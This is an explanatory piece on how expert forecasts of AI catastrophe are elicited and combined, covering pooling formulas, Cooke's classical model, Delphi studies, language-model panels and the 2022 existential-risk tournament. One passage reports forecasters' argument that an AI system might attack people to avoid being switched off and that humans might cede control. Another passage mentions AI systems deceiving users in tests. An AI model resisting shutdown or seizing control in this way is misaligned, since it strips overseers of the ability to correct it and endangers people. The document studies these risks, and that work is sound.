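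Asking for a separate probability for each route and adding them up should have a stronger effect, since the expert has to consider each one. If there were four routes to catastrophe and one option for "none of these", the habit of dividing probability evenly among the options would also pull the total towards 80%. Unless the routes exclude one another, the sum also counts some futures twice, because an AI system that escapes control might also design the virus.

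Support theory may also help explain the gap between tasks and occupations. People who had just considered surgeons, AI researchers and the last job to be automated had been reminded of specific reasons why full automation might take a long time, which could have strengthened the support for "not yet". This is only a guess, because nobody seems to have run the survey without the earlier questions.

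A more detailed description can make an estimate more accurate or less. More than 90% of deaths in the United States are due to natural causes, so the 73% total for the separate causes was closer to the truth than the 58% for the whole category. The students who judged the whole category had apparently overlooked much of what was in it. But when Tversky and Koehler divided unnatural causes into accidents, murder and the rest, the total rose there too, even though people had already overestimated that category. So a list of routes to AI catastrophe may remind an expert of real dangers they had neglected, or it may inflate an estimate that was already too high.

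Experts tend to give a lower probability when a question divides a catastrophe into steps that must all happen than when it lists routes that would each be enough, because they multiply the probabilities of the steps but add those of the routes.

### What random wording can establish

Organisers can measure how much a question's form matters by assigning different forms at random, and sometimes it hardly matters. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research all saw examples of such research. Half also saw an example about reducing bias in AI systems, and their answers were almost the same as those of the other half. Without that comparison, a critic could have claimed that the result depended on the choice of examples.

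Repeating the same forms over time also makes changes in opinion easier to see, even if every form is biased. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for automating every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. In 2023, even the format that produced the later date for tasks put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. Researchers' expectations therefore almost certainly moved earlier, although we can't tell from the survey which date to believe.

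Random assignment can't show which form of a question gives more accurate answers, because that requires an outcome to compare the answers with. Outcomes now exist for several of the 39 tasks that respondents forecast, because AI systems have since done them. One such task is writing a history essay good enough for high marks at school. Researchers could check whether the people asked for years or the people asked for probabilities came closer on those tasks. But the format that works better for a task expected within ten years might not work better for an event that most respondents consider unlikely.

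Forecasts of extinction can't be checked against an outcome, but the organisers can still ask for them in percentages and in odds, with and without a list of possible routes to extinction, and publish each set of answers separately. If the experts' median stayed between 2% and 5% in every version, the form of the question would matter little. If it ranged from 5% to one in a million, a single published median would depend mostly on how the question was asked.

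## How should differing probabilities be combined, and should better performers count for more?

Experts who answer the same clear question in the same format will still disagree, and a government that wants a single probability has to combine their answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The obvious approach is to weight them equally, but there are several ways to do that, and the highest combined probability they produce is more than seven times the lowest.

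### Three ways to give everyone an equal say

The mean of the five answers is 12.7%, the median is 3%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. We multiply the five experts' odds together, take the fifth root, which is 0.0169, and convert that back into a probability.

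The three methods respond very differently when one expert gives a more extreme answer:

| | Original answers | Lowest answer is 0.0001%, not 0.01% | Highest answer is 95%, not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.7% | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |

The mean makes sense if we think one of the five experts has the right probability and we have no idea which. It also suits decisions based on expected losses. If a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, the five experts' expected losses average £127 billion, or 12.7% of the cost. But the expert who said 50% accounts for 10 of those 12.7 percentage points. If that expert meant "I don't know" and we leave the answer out, the mean falls to 3.4%.

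The median is the middle answer when all are ranked, so one careless answer of 50% has little effect on it. But for the same reason, a lone expert who has noticed a real danger has no more influence than one who is guessing.

The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios rather than differences, so moving from 0.01% to 0.1% counts about as much as moving from 1% to 9%. That is reasonable if the experts have thought carefully about very small probabilities. However, the members of the public who answered 2% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 30 million when asked for odds clearly hadn't, and AI experts may not have either. A single answer of 0% also makes the result zero, whatever the other experts say.

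An advantage of the geometric mean is that if a discovery doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too. With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether we pool before or after the discovery. Doubling every expert's odds would raise the mean from 12.7% to 18.3%, but doubling the odds of 12.7% itself would give 22.5%.

For a decision about expected losses, the mean is the easiest of the three to defend, as long as every answer is a real estimate. If some may not be, the median is safer. Either way, the organisers should publish the individual answers, because readers can't tell from a single figure such as 12.7% or 1.7% how the answers differed.

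### Moving the pooled forecast away from 50%

Researchers sometimes extremize a pooled forecast, which means moving it further from 50%. The usual formula, which Han and Budescu describe, raises the odds to a power called γ (gamma):

new odds = (old odds)^γ

A γ of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, a higher γ moves it towards 0% or 100%, and a lower γ moves it towards 50%. If γ is 2, a forecast of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81).

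Moving the average forecast further from 50% can be right when forecasters have different information. If two analysts both start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that divides the odds by nine, each will say 10%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should divide the odds by nine twice and say 1.2%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 10%. If both analysts had read the same report, 10% would be correct. AI experts mostly read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so they are probably closer to this second case.

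The calculation also works only if the analysts started at 50%. Suppose they had started at 1%, and separate evidence had raised each of them to 3%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should then say about 9%, which is closer to 50% than either forecast, but extremizing 3% with a γ of 2 would give 0.1%. So even the direction of the correction depends on the starting probability, and people can't agree on a starting probability for AI catastrophe.

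Analysts normally choose the γ that would have worked best on questions that have already resolved. In the IARPA tournaments, Mellers and colleagues found that the best γ was generally above 1. Baron and colleagues found that experts' forecasts needed less extremizing than other people's, and that medians needed less than means. Han and Budescu found that more than half of professional economists' forecasts for euro-zone inflation and unemployment would have scored best with a γ below 1.

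Extremizing is therefore justified when the forecasters have separate information and γ has been estimated from similar questions with known answers. Neither condition holds for AI catastrophe. An analyst who used a γ of 2 would turn the five experts' median of 3% into 0.1%, with no evidence that 0.1% is more accurate.

### Cooke's classical model

So far, all five experts have had equal weight, regardless of how accurately they estimate. Performance weighting gives more weight to those who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Its best-known form is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues first proposed in 1988. The model has since spread from nuclear safety to other fields.

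For each unknown quantity, in both the seed questions and the questions of real interest, experts give three values, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert asked how many AI incidents a public database will record next year might answer 200, 350 and 900. This means they see a 5% chance that the number is below 200, a 50% chance that it is below 350, and a 95% chance that it is below 900.

These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the four intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 times over 20 seed questions.

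The calibration score measures how far the real split is from this ideal. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula. Let M be the number of seed questions, s₁ to s₄ the shares of true values that fell into each interval, and p₁ to p₄ the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). Then:

D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

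calibration score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds D

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The score is a p-value, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the ideal split by at least this much by chance.

Suppose the true values fall evenly, with 5 in each interval. Each share is 0.25, so D = 40 × [0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45)], or about 20.4, and the score is about 0.00014. Here are some other results for 20 seed questions:

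| Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th percentile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

The ranges from the expert in the bottom row should have contained 90% of the true values but contained only half. The expert in the third row made the opposite mistake, giving ranges so wide that they contained every true value.

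Small differences in the score mean little. With only ten seed questions, nobody can score above 0.83, because 5% of true values should fall beyond each end of an expert's range, and a single value is already 10%. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions. The one whose medians were exactly right on four questions scored 0.39, and the other scored 0.83. The formula counts a value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, so the exact medians made the split between the two middle intervals look uneven.

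An expert could get a good calibration score by giving wide ranges of little use to anyone, so the classical model also has an information score. For each question, let r₁ to r₄ be the widths of the expert's four intervals as shares of the whole range of possible values. Then:

information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

If the quantity is a percentage, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, because those answers spread probability evenly from 0 to 100. Answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The expert's overall information score is the average across questions.

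An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information if their calibration score reaches a cutoff, and zero otherwise. Analysts usually try different cutoffs and keep the one whose pooled forecast scores best on the seed questions.

In an example with three experts, the first two both have a calibration score of 0.62, with information scores of 0.55 and 1.15. The third gives very narrow ranges, with an information score of 3, but has a calibration score of 0.00014. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.341, 0.713 and 0.0004, so the first expert gets 32% of the weight and the second gets 68%. The third gets almost none, even without a cutoff, because narrow ranges can't make up for such poor calibration.

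The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles would be easier but can give absurd results. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, a range both experts think is very unlikely.

### How well performance weights have worked

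Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, tested the classical model on 49 studies done since 2006, covering topics from volcanoes and melting ice sheets to airport safety. The 516 experts in these studies gave a total of 6,508 answers to seed questions. Only 133 had a calibration score above 0.05, but most studies had at least one or two who did.

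A fair test of the weights requires seed questions that weren't used to set them. Cooke and colleagues set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the pooled forecast on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten seed questions). Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, as measured by calibration × information.

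The gain from performance weights came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. The difference is small on this scale, but it means the case for performance weights depends on how much one values a narrow range. Someone mainly worried about failing to foresee a disaster might reasonably prefer the wider range that equal weights give.

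Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates with the true values, using the plain average of the experts' medians as the baseline. They report that a performance-weighted average of the medians was 43% closer to the truth than the baseline, and that the median of the performance-weighted distribution was 58% closer. Here, "58% closer" means that the baseline's errors were 1.58 times as large, so performance weighting reduced the errors by about 37%. The 43% figure corresponds to a reduction of about 30%.

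Taking the median of an equally weighted distribution was 29% better than the baseline, a reduction in error of about 22%. Organisers could get that improvement without writing any seed questions. Cooke and colleagues don't describe holding back any questions for this comparison, so it may overstate the benefit of performance weighting. Eggstaff and colleagues did hold questions back. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of Eggstaff and colleagues' predictions.

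In a separate test, Cooke and colleagues checked whether some experts are really better than others or just luckier. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mix of real people's answers. If the real experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration would be higher than in 95% of the shuffles in only about two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20. This is good evidence that skill persists from one seed question to another within the same study, though it doesn't show that it extends to a different kind of question.

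The decision scientist Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights work on questions that didn't help to set them. In 2008 he removed one seed question at a time from 14 studies, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of the 14, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng later repeated the exercise and found a significant advantage for performance weights with 28 studies, but none with 40.

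Colson and Cooke reply that removing questions one at a time is unfair to performance weights, and give a coin-toss example. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the experts did equally well and their pooled forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining nine results are four times as likely under the first expert's probabilities as under the second's, so the first expert gets 80% of the weight. This lowers the pooled probability of tails to 32%, and that forecast is then tested on the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the pooled probability of heads to 32%.

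The example shows how unstable weights can be when they depend on a few questions, but it only works because the tosses split evenly. Averaged over all possible outcomes of ten tosses, the test correctly measures how well weights based on nine tosses predict a tenth. The larger tests are a better answer to Clemen. Colson and Cooke held back 20% of the questions and found that performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, and 16 more studies brought the total to 42 of 49. Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, who also say that other researchers' code contained errors, so a large independent test would be valuable.

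Performance weights also help most when a panel includes a very well-calibrated expert. Among the 49 studies, the pooled forecast typically scored 2.1 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as high when it wasn't.

### Why AI catastrophe fits the model badly

The 49 studies include some on terrorism, political violence and geopolitics, but none on AI. No published study seems to use the classical model to weight experts on AI catastrophe, perhaps partly because the method is poorly suited to the question.

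Hanea and Nane say that the best seed questions are predictions that come from the same field as the question of interest and resolve soon after the experts answer. If the question of interest is how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, a good seed question is how many were unvaccinated in recent years, provided the official report comes out next month. AI changes so quickly that organisers could easily find 20 questions on test scores, prices or investment that would resolve within a few months.

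Such questions may measure the wrong skill. Someone who predicts next spring's test scores accurately probably understands how fast AI is improving, but may know little about whether people could control a much more capable system. Hanea and Nane share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill at one type of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Researchers can learn whether accurate short-run forecasters hold different views on extinction only by asking the same people both kinds of question, as some forecasting tournaments do.

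The classical model is also designed for quantities, while an AI catastrophe is an event that either happens or doesn't. Cooke proposed a version for the probabilities of events, but researchers have rarely used it. It requires many more seed questions, and the standard software doesn't include it.

Organisers could try to get round this by asking for a quantity, such as the number of people AI will have directly killed by 2100, but the answers could hide large disagreements about extreme outcomes. Suppose one expert thinks a disaster that kills hundreds of millions has a 0.1% chance, and another thinks it has a 4% chance. Both chances are below 5%, so the disaster lies beyond both experts' 95th percentiles, and they could give the same three values. The classical model also normally stops a distribution slightly above the highest 95th percentile that anyone gave, so if every expert thought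 the disaster had less than a 5% chance, the pooled forecast could give it a probability of zero.

The choice of seed questions could also decide the result. Suppose that, of the five experts at the start, the one who said 10% builds AI systems and the one who said 0.4% studies how governments regulate technology. Seed questions about technical progress might give the first expert 80% of the weight and the second 20%, for a pooled probability of 8.1%. Questions about new laws might reverse the weights, for a pooled probability of 2.3%. Both sets of questions are relevant to AI catastrophe, and no outcome could show which set is better. Cooke and colleagues say that in a 2018 study of ice sheets, a more settled subject, agreeing on the best seed questions took longer than writing them.

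Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the method as best suited to quantities that scientists could measure in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans when they already have measurements from other animals. They also accept that nobody may have expertise in predicting an outcome that depends heavily on behaviour. Researchers can measure how often today's AI systems deceive users in tests, which is a little like having results from other animals. But whether such deception leads to a catastrophe depends on what companies and governments do about it.

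Better performers should probably count for more on questions that resemble the seed questions. But nobody has shown that performance on seed questions reflects skill at estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, so equal weights are easier to defend for that estimate.

### Discussion before pooling

Experts may also improve their answers by hearing one another's reasons before the answers are combined. The best-known way to organise this is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert first answers alone and explains why. A facilitator then circulates a summary of the answers and reasons without naming anyone, and the experts can revise their answers. This usually continues for two or three rounds. Anonymity gives the experts less reason to defer to a famous colleague or to defend their first answer out of pride.

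Answers often move closer together over the rounds, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Anca Hanea and other researchers tested a related method, IDEA, in the same IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Groups of about ten people answered privately, saw and discussed each other's answers, and then answered privately again. The researchers averaged the second answers without trying to get everyone to agree.

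*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, reports results from 150 people and 155 questions. Most people who changed their answers after the discussion improved their Brier scores. People who commented more and shared more material also scored better. However, no control group answered twice without a discussion, so people may have improved just by thinking again. The most active participants may also have already been the most diligent forecasters.

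Hanea and colleagues had enough data to test Cooke's weights on only one group in one year, and found a slight improvement that could have been due to chance. The group was made up of the previous year's best forecasters, who probably differed less in skill than members of an ordinary panel, so there was little difference for the weights to reflect. The result therefore doesn't show that discussion is more useful than weighting. An organiser could also do both, by holding the discussion first and then weighting the final answers.

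On a subject like AI catastrophe, discussion also lets experts discover that they have understood a question differently. Ana and Ben, who answered 2% and 20% while holding the same beliefs, would probably notice the misunderstanding as soon as they read each other's reasons.

### A Delphi study of 272 AI experts

In the largest recent Delphi study of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 people completed. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, dividing 100% for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, experts saw anonymous comments and charts of everyone's answers.

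The experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments take no further measures. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective measures, these two estimates fell to about 12%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

These figures are much higher than those from LEAP, probably mostly because the two studies defined catastrophe differently. LEAP's experts gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 a median probability of 1%, even if progress is rapid. In LEAP, a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. In the Delphi study, one million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy was enough. LEAP's own experts thought smaller AI disasters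 were far more likely.

The pooling method also matters. Saeri and colleagues published means, while LEAP's figures are medians. An expert who had no idea and divided 100% evenly among the five levels would have given catastrophic harm 20%, close to the highest averages in the Saeri study. Nobody has shown that many experts did this, but the data are public, so someone could calculate the medians and count the even splits.

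It is hard to tell how much the discussion helped, because Saeri and colleagues filled in each person's earlier answers in later rounds to save them time. An unchanged answer could mean that the expert had reconsidered and kept it, or had simply moved on. They set a threshold for agreement on who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them, but not for agreement on the chances of harm. On severity, the experts still disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues write that "the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements.

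Some questions were also still unclear after three rounds. Experts disagreed about what they were supposed to judge for one risk, the mistreatment of AI systems, because the scale described harm only to people and institutions. The researchers left that risk out of their charts. The scale also had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so a clairvoyant who foresaw a $50 billion loss wouldn't have known where to put it.

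Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that volunteers for such a study may be unusually worried. They had no seed questions to show which specialists were well calibrated.

### Language models as panellists

A Delphi study can take months, so researchers have tried replacing the human experts with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst or former intelligence officer. Each copy answered questions and explained its reasoning, and another copy summarised the responses for the next round. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since surpassed.

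In the first test, the panels predicted how well an AI system had done on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other systems. They did this in a single round, without discussion. Their predictions were off by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, while the average of the other systems' results was off by 12 to 20. The correlation between predicted and actual results was between 0.91 and 0.98. But when the researchers hid the names of the systems and tasks, most of this accuracy disappeared. The panels were good at applying what they knew about particular AI systems, which is quite different from judging an event that has never happened.

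Lorenz and Fritz then compared the models with people. In an earlier study, two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. The two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 5 points, so it was closer to that panel than the second human panel was. This suggests that GPT-5.1 imitated the first panel fairly well, but it doesn't show which panel was right.

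The models did worse on questions about the distant future. For a study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, they estimated about 65 millimetres by 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, one model's estimate was 2.6 times the other's. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the panels diverge most on long horizons and open-ended counts, where human panels are also least certain. They did not ask about extinction by 2100, but such a question would have the same difficulty.

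Language models may be more useful for testing questions. When both models gave surprisingly low estimates of ransom payments, Lorenz and Fritz read their reasoning and found that most of the copies had misread the question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, giving $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount payers give, but four of the five copies in each panel had started from the average over all victims, $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, the gap largely closed. Organisers of a survey on AI catastrophe could use models to look for such problems before sending it to hundreds of people.

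Five copies of a model should not be counted as five experts. On one set of questions, copies with different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after seeing the summary. Different models given the same role still differed by 4.4 points. Agreement within a panel came mostly from using the same model, and it made the answers look more certain than they were. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and the differences between models, not from how closely a panel agrees at the end.

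## What have forecasting tournaments on existential risk found?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the same people made forecasts about human extinction and about events whose outcomes would be known within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it to learn whether people with a record of accurate forecasts see the same dangers as people who study them, and whether either group could persuade the other. The idea came partly from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within about a century. Many people cited Ord's numbers, although they were one person's judgement.

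### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers must have been swapped.)

The superforecasters had earned the title in the IARPA tournaments or in later ones run by the company Good Judgment. The organisers recruited experts by advertising and by writing to university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. Some of those chosen were early in their careers. For example, eight of the 14 specialists in biological risk were graduate students.

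Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all fields. They discussed the questions and could revise their answers.
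3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and people could revise again.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of other teams and had a last chance to change its own.

Every forecaster had to estimate the main extinction risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also got a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024. They explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing about five million words in total.

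Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on questions resolved by then. A bonus paid in 2100 would have been too far away to motivate participants, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. Participants received no reward for their own estimates of extinction risk, which are the ones usually quoted.

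### What the two groups said about AI

An AI catastrophe in the XPT had to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, as in the later LEAP surveys. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar gives these medians from the end of the tournament:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
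| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. But if we divide each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe, we get 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. So the groups seem to have roughly agreed on how often a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would end up killing almost everyone. They disagreed mainly about whether such a disaster would happen at all. (This is only a rough comparison, because the two medians in each ratio may come from different people.)

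Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. For nuclear war, experts gave 0.5% and superforecasters 0.07%. Karger points out that the groups agreed on the risk for which a base rate is easiest to estimate. This agreement makes it less likely that the experts were just bad with small numbers, and it suggests that the gap on AI comes from what people use in place of a base rate.

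Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The experts expected an AI system with a long list of advanced abilities by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

The teams' written arguments show a similar split. Sceptics wrote that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. They also expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems. The more worried forecasters replied that people would hand over control because doing so would be much more efficient, and that an AI system might attack to avoid being switched off and would need to succeed only once.

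Despite this gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. A superforecaster can think extinction from AI is unlikely and still think too few people are working to prevent it.

### How firm the medians are

The confidence intervals for these medians show how much each median might have changed with a different sample of similar people. For extinction from all causes by 2100, the upper end of the 95% interval was only about twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times for experts, as a reader noted in a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. These narrow intervals don't show how unsure each person was, and the whole group could still be far from the truth.

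The experts' 3% for AI is the median of only 29 answers. A 95% interval for that median runs from about the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest, a range that includes nearly half of them. The median also changes when a few people are left out. Hadshar reports that the median tournament forecast was 2% rather than 3% among the 21 AI experts who filled in a survey after the tournament, and 0.225% rather than 0.38% among the 78 superforecasters who did.

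### Four months of debate

Before any discussion, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.5%. By the end of the tournament, these medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters also lowered theirs, which moved them slightly further from the experts' original view.

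Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's forecasts much. Karger puts little weight on the fall in the experts' forecasts. It is statistically significant only if we treat everyone's forecasts as independent, but people had spent months discussing them. News about AI safety during those months could also have made the experts less worried.

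One possible reason is that the experts who signed up were more worried than most people in their fields. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to another comment on the announcement. The LEAP results support this explanation. LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 even assuming rapid progress, while the XPT's AI experts gave 12% without that assumption.

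Selection could also have worked in the other direction. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks. But selection explains why the groups started so far apart better than it explains why they stayed there, unless the tournament attracted people who were unusually sure of themselves.

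Dropout is a bigger problem for judging how much the debate persuaded people. About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left before the end. Since the final medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, they probably include the last forecasts of people who had left and could no longer change them. That would make the debate look less persuasive than it was for those who stayed. Karger thinks dropout had little effect on the final risk estimates, because even the people who stayed rarely changed their minds.

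The quality of the debate also varied. Karger, who followed it as it happened, found some exchanges excellent but compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Sometimes an expert would cite Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would stall. A participant who commented on the announcement recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waiting so long for a response, more than a week, that the reasoning was hard to remember. This participant's teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant had wanted to set up calls because comment threads seemed a poor way to settle such complicated questions.

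Better conversations might have brought participants closer to agreement, but probably not by much. In a follow-up, 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI talked by video and spent far longer on the subject, but their views barely converged.

People with different starting assumptions can also accept the same argument and still give very different estimates. If an expert who puts the risk of extinction at 6% and a superforecaster who puts it at 0.5% both accept an argument that halves the odds, their estimates should fall to 3.1% and 0.25%. The expert's estimate would still be about twelve times the superforecaster's.

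The disagreement itself had little effect on people's forecasts, which is harder to explain. Superforecasters had some reason to raise their estimates after learning that AI specialists saw a much higher risk, and specialists had some reason to lower theirs after hearing from people with better forecasting records. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried others were about the distant future.

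That evidence fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. If the danger from AI comes late, someone who understood this would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates of other people's worry are stronger evidence, because the organisers could check that they were wrong.

Some of the disagreement was about timing. The survey after the tournament asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports these medians for the people who answered:

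| Extinction risk | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The ratio is much smaller when forecasters assume AGI and look a century further ahead. However, the follow-up questions didn't define human extinction or specify that AI had to cause it, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

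### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The total is 172 rather than 45 presumably because it counts each deadline separately. The resolved questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

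Both groups had greatly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities they gave to four results that occurred:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
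| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On a yes-or-no question about the olympiad, a forecast of 2.3% would have received a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% would have received 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

The four results weren't independent, because a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could have thrown off all four forecasts. The results are good evidence that the superforecasters made that mistake, but they shouldn't count as four separate failures. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four results would happen, but that calculation assumes they were independent.

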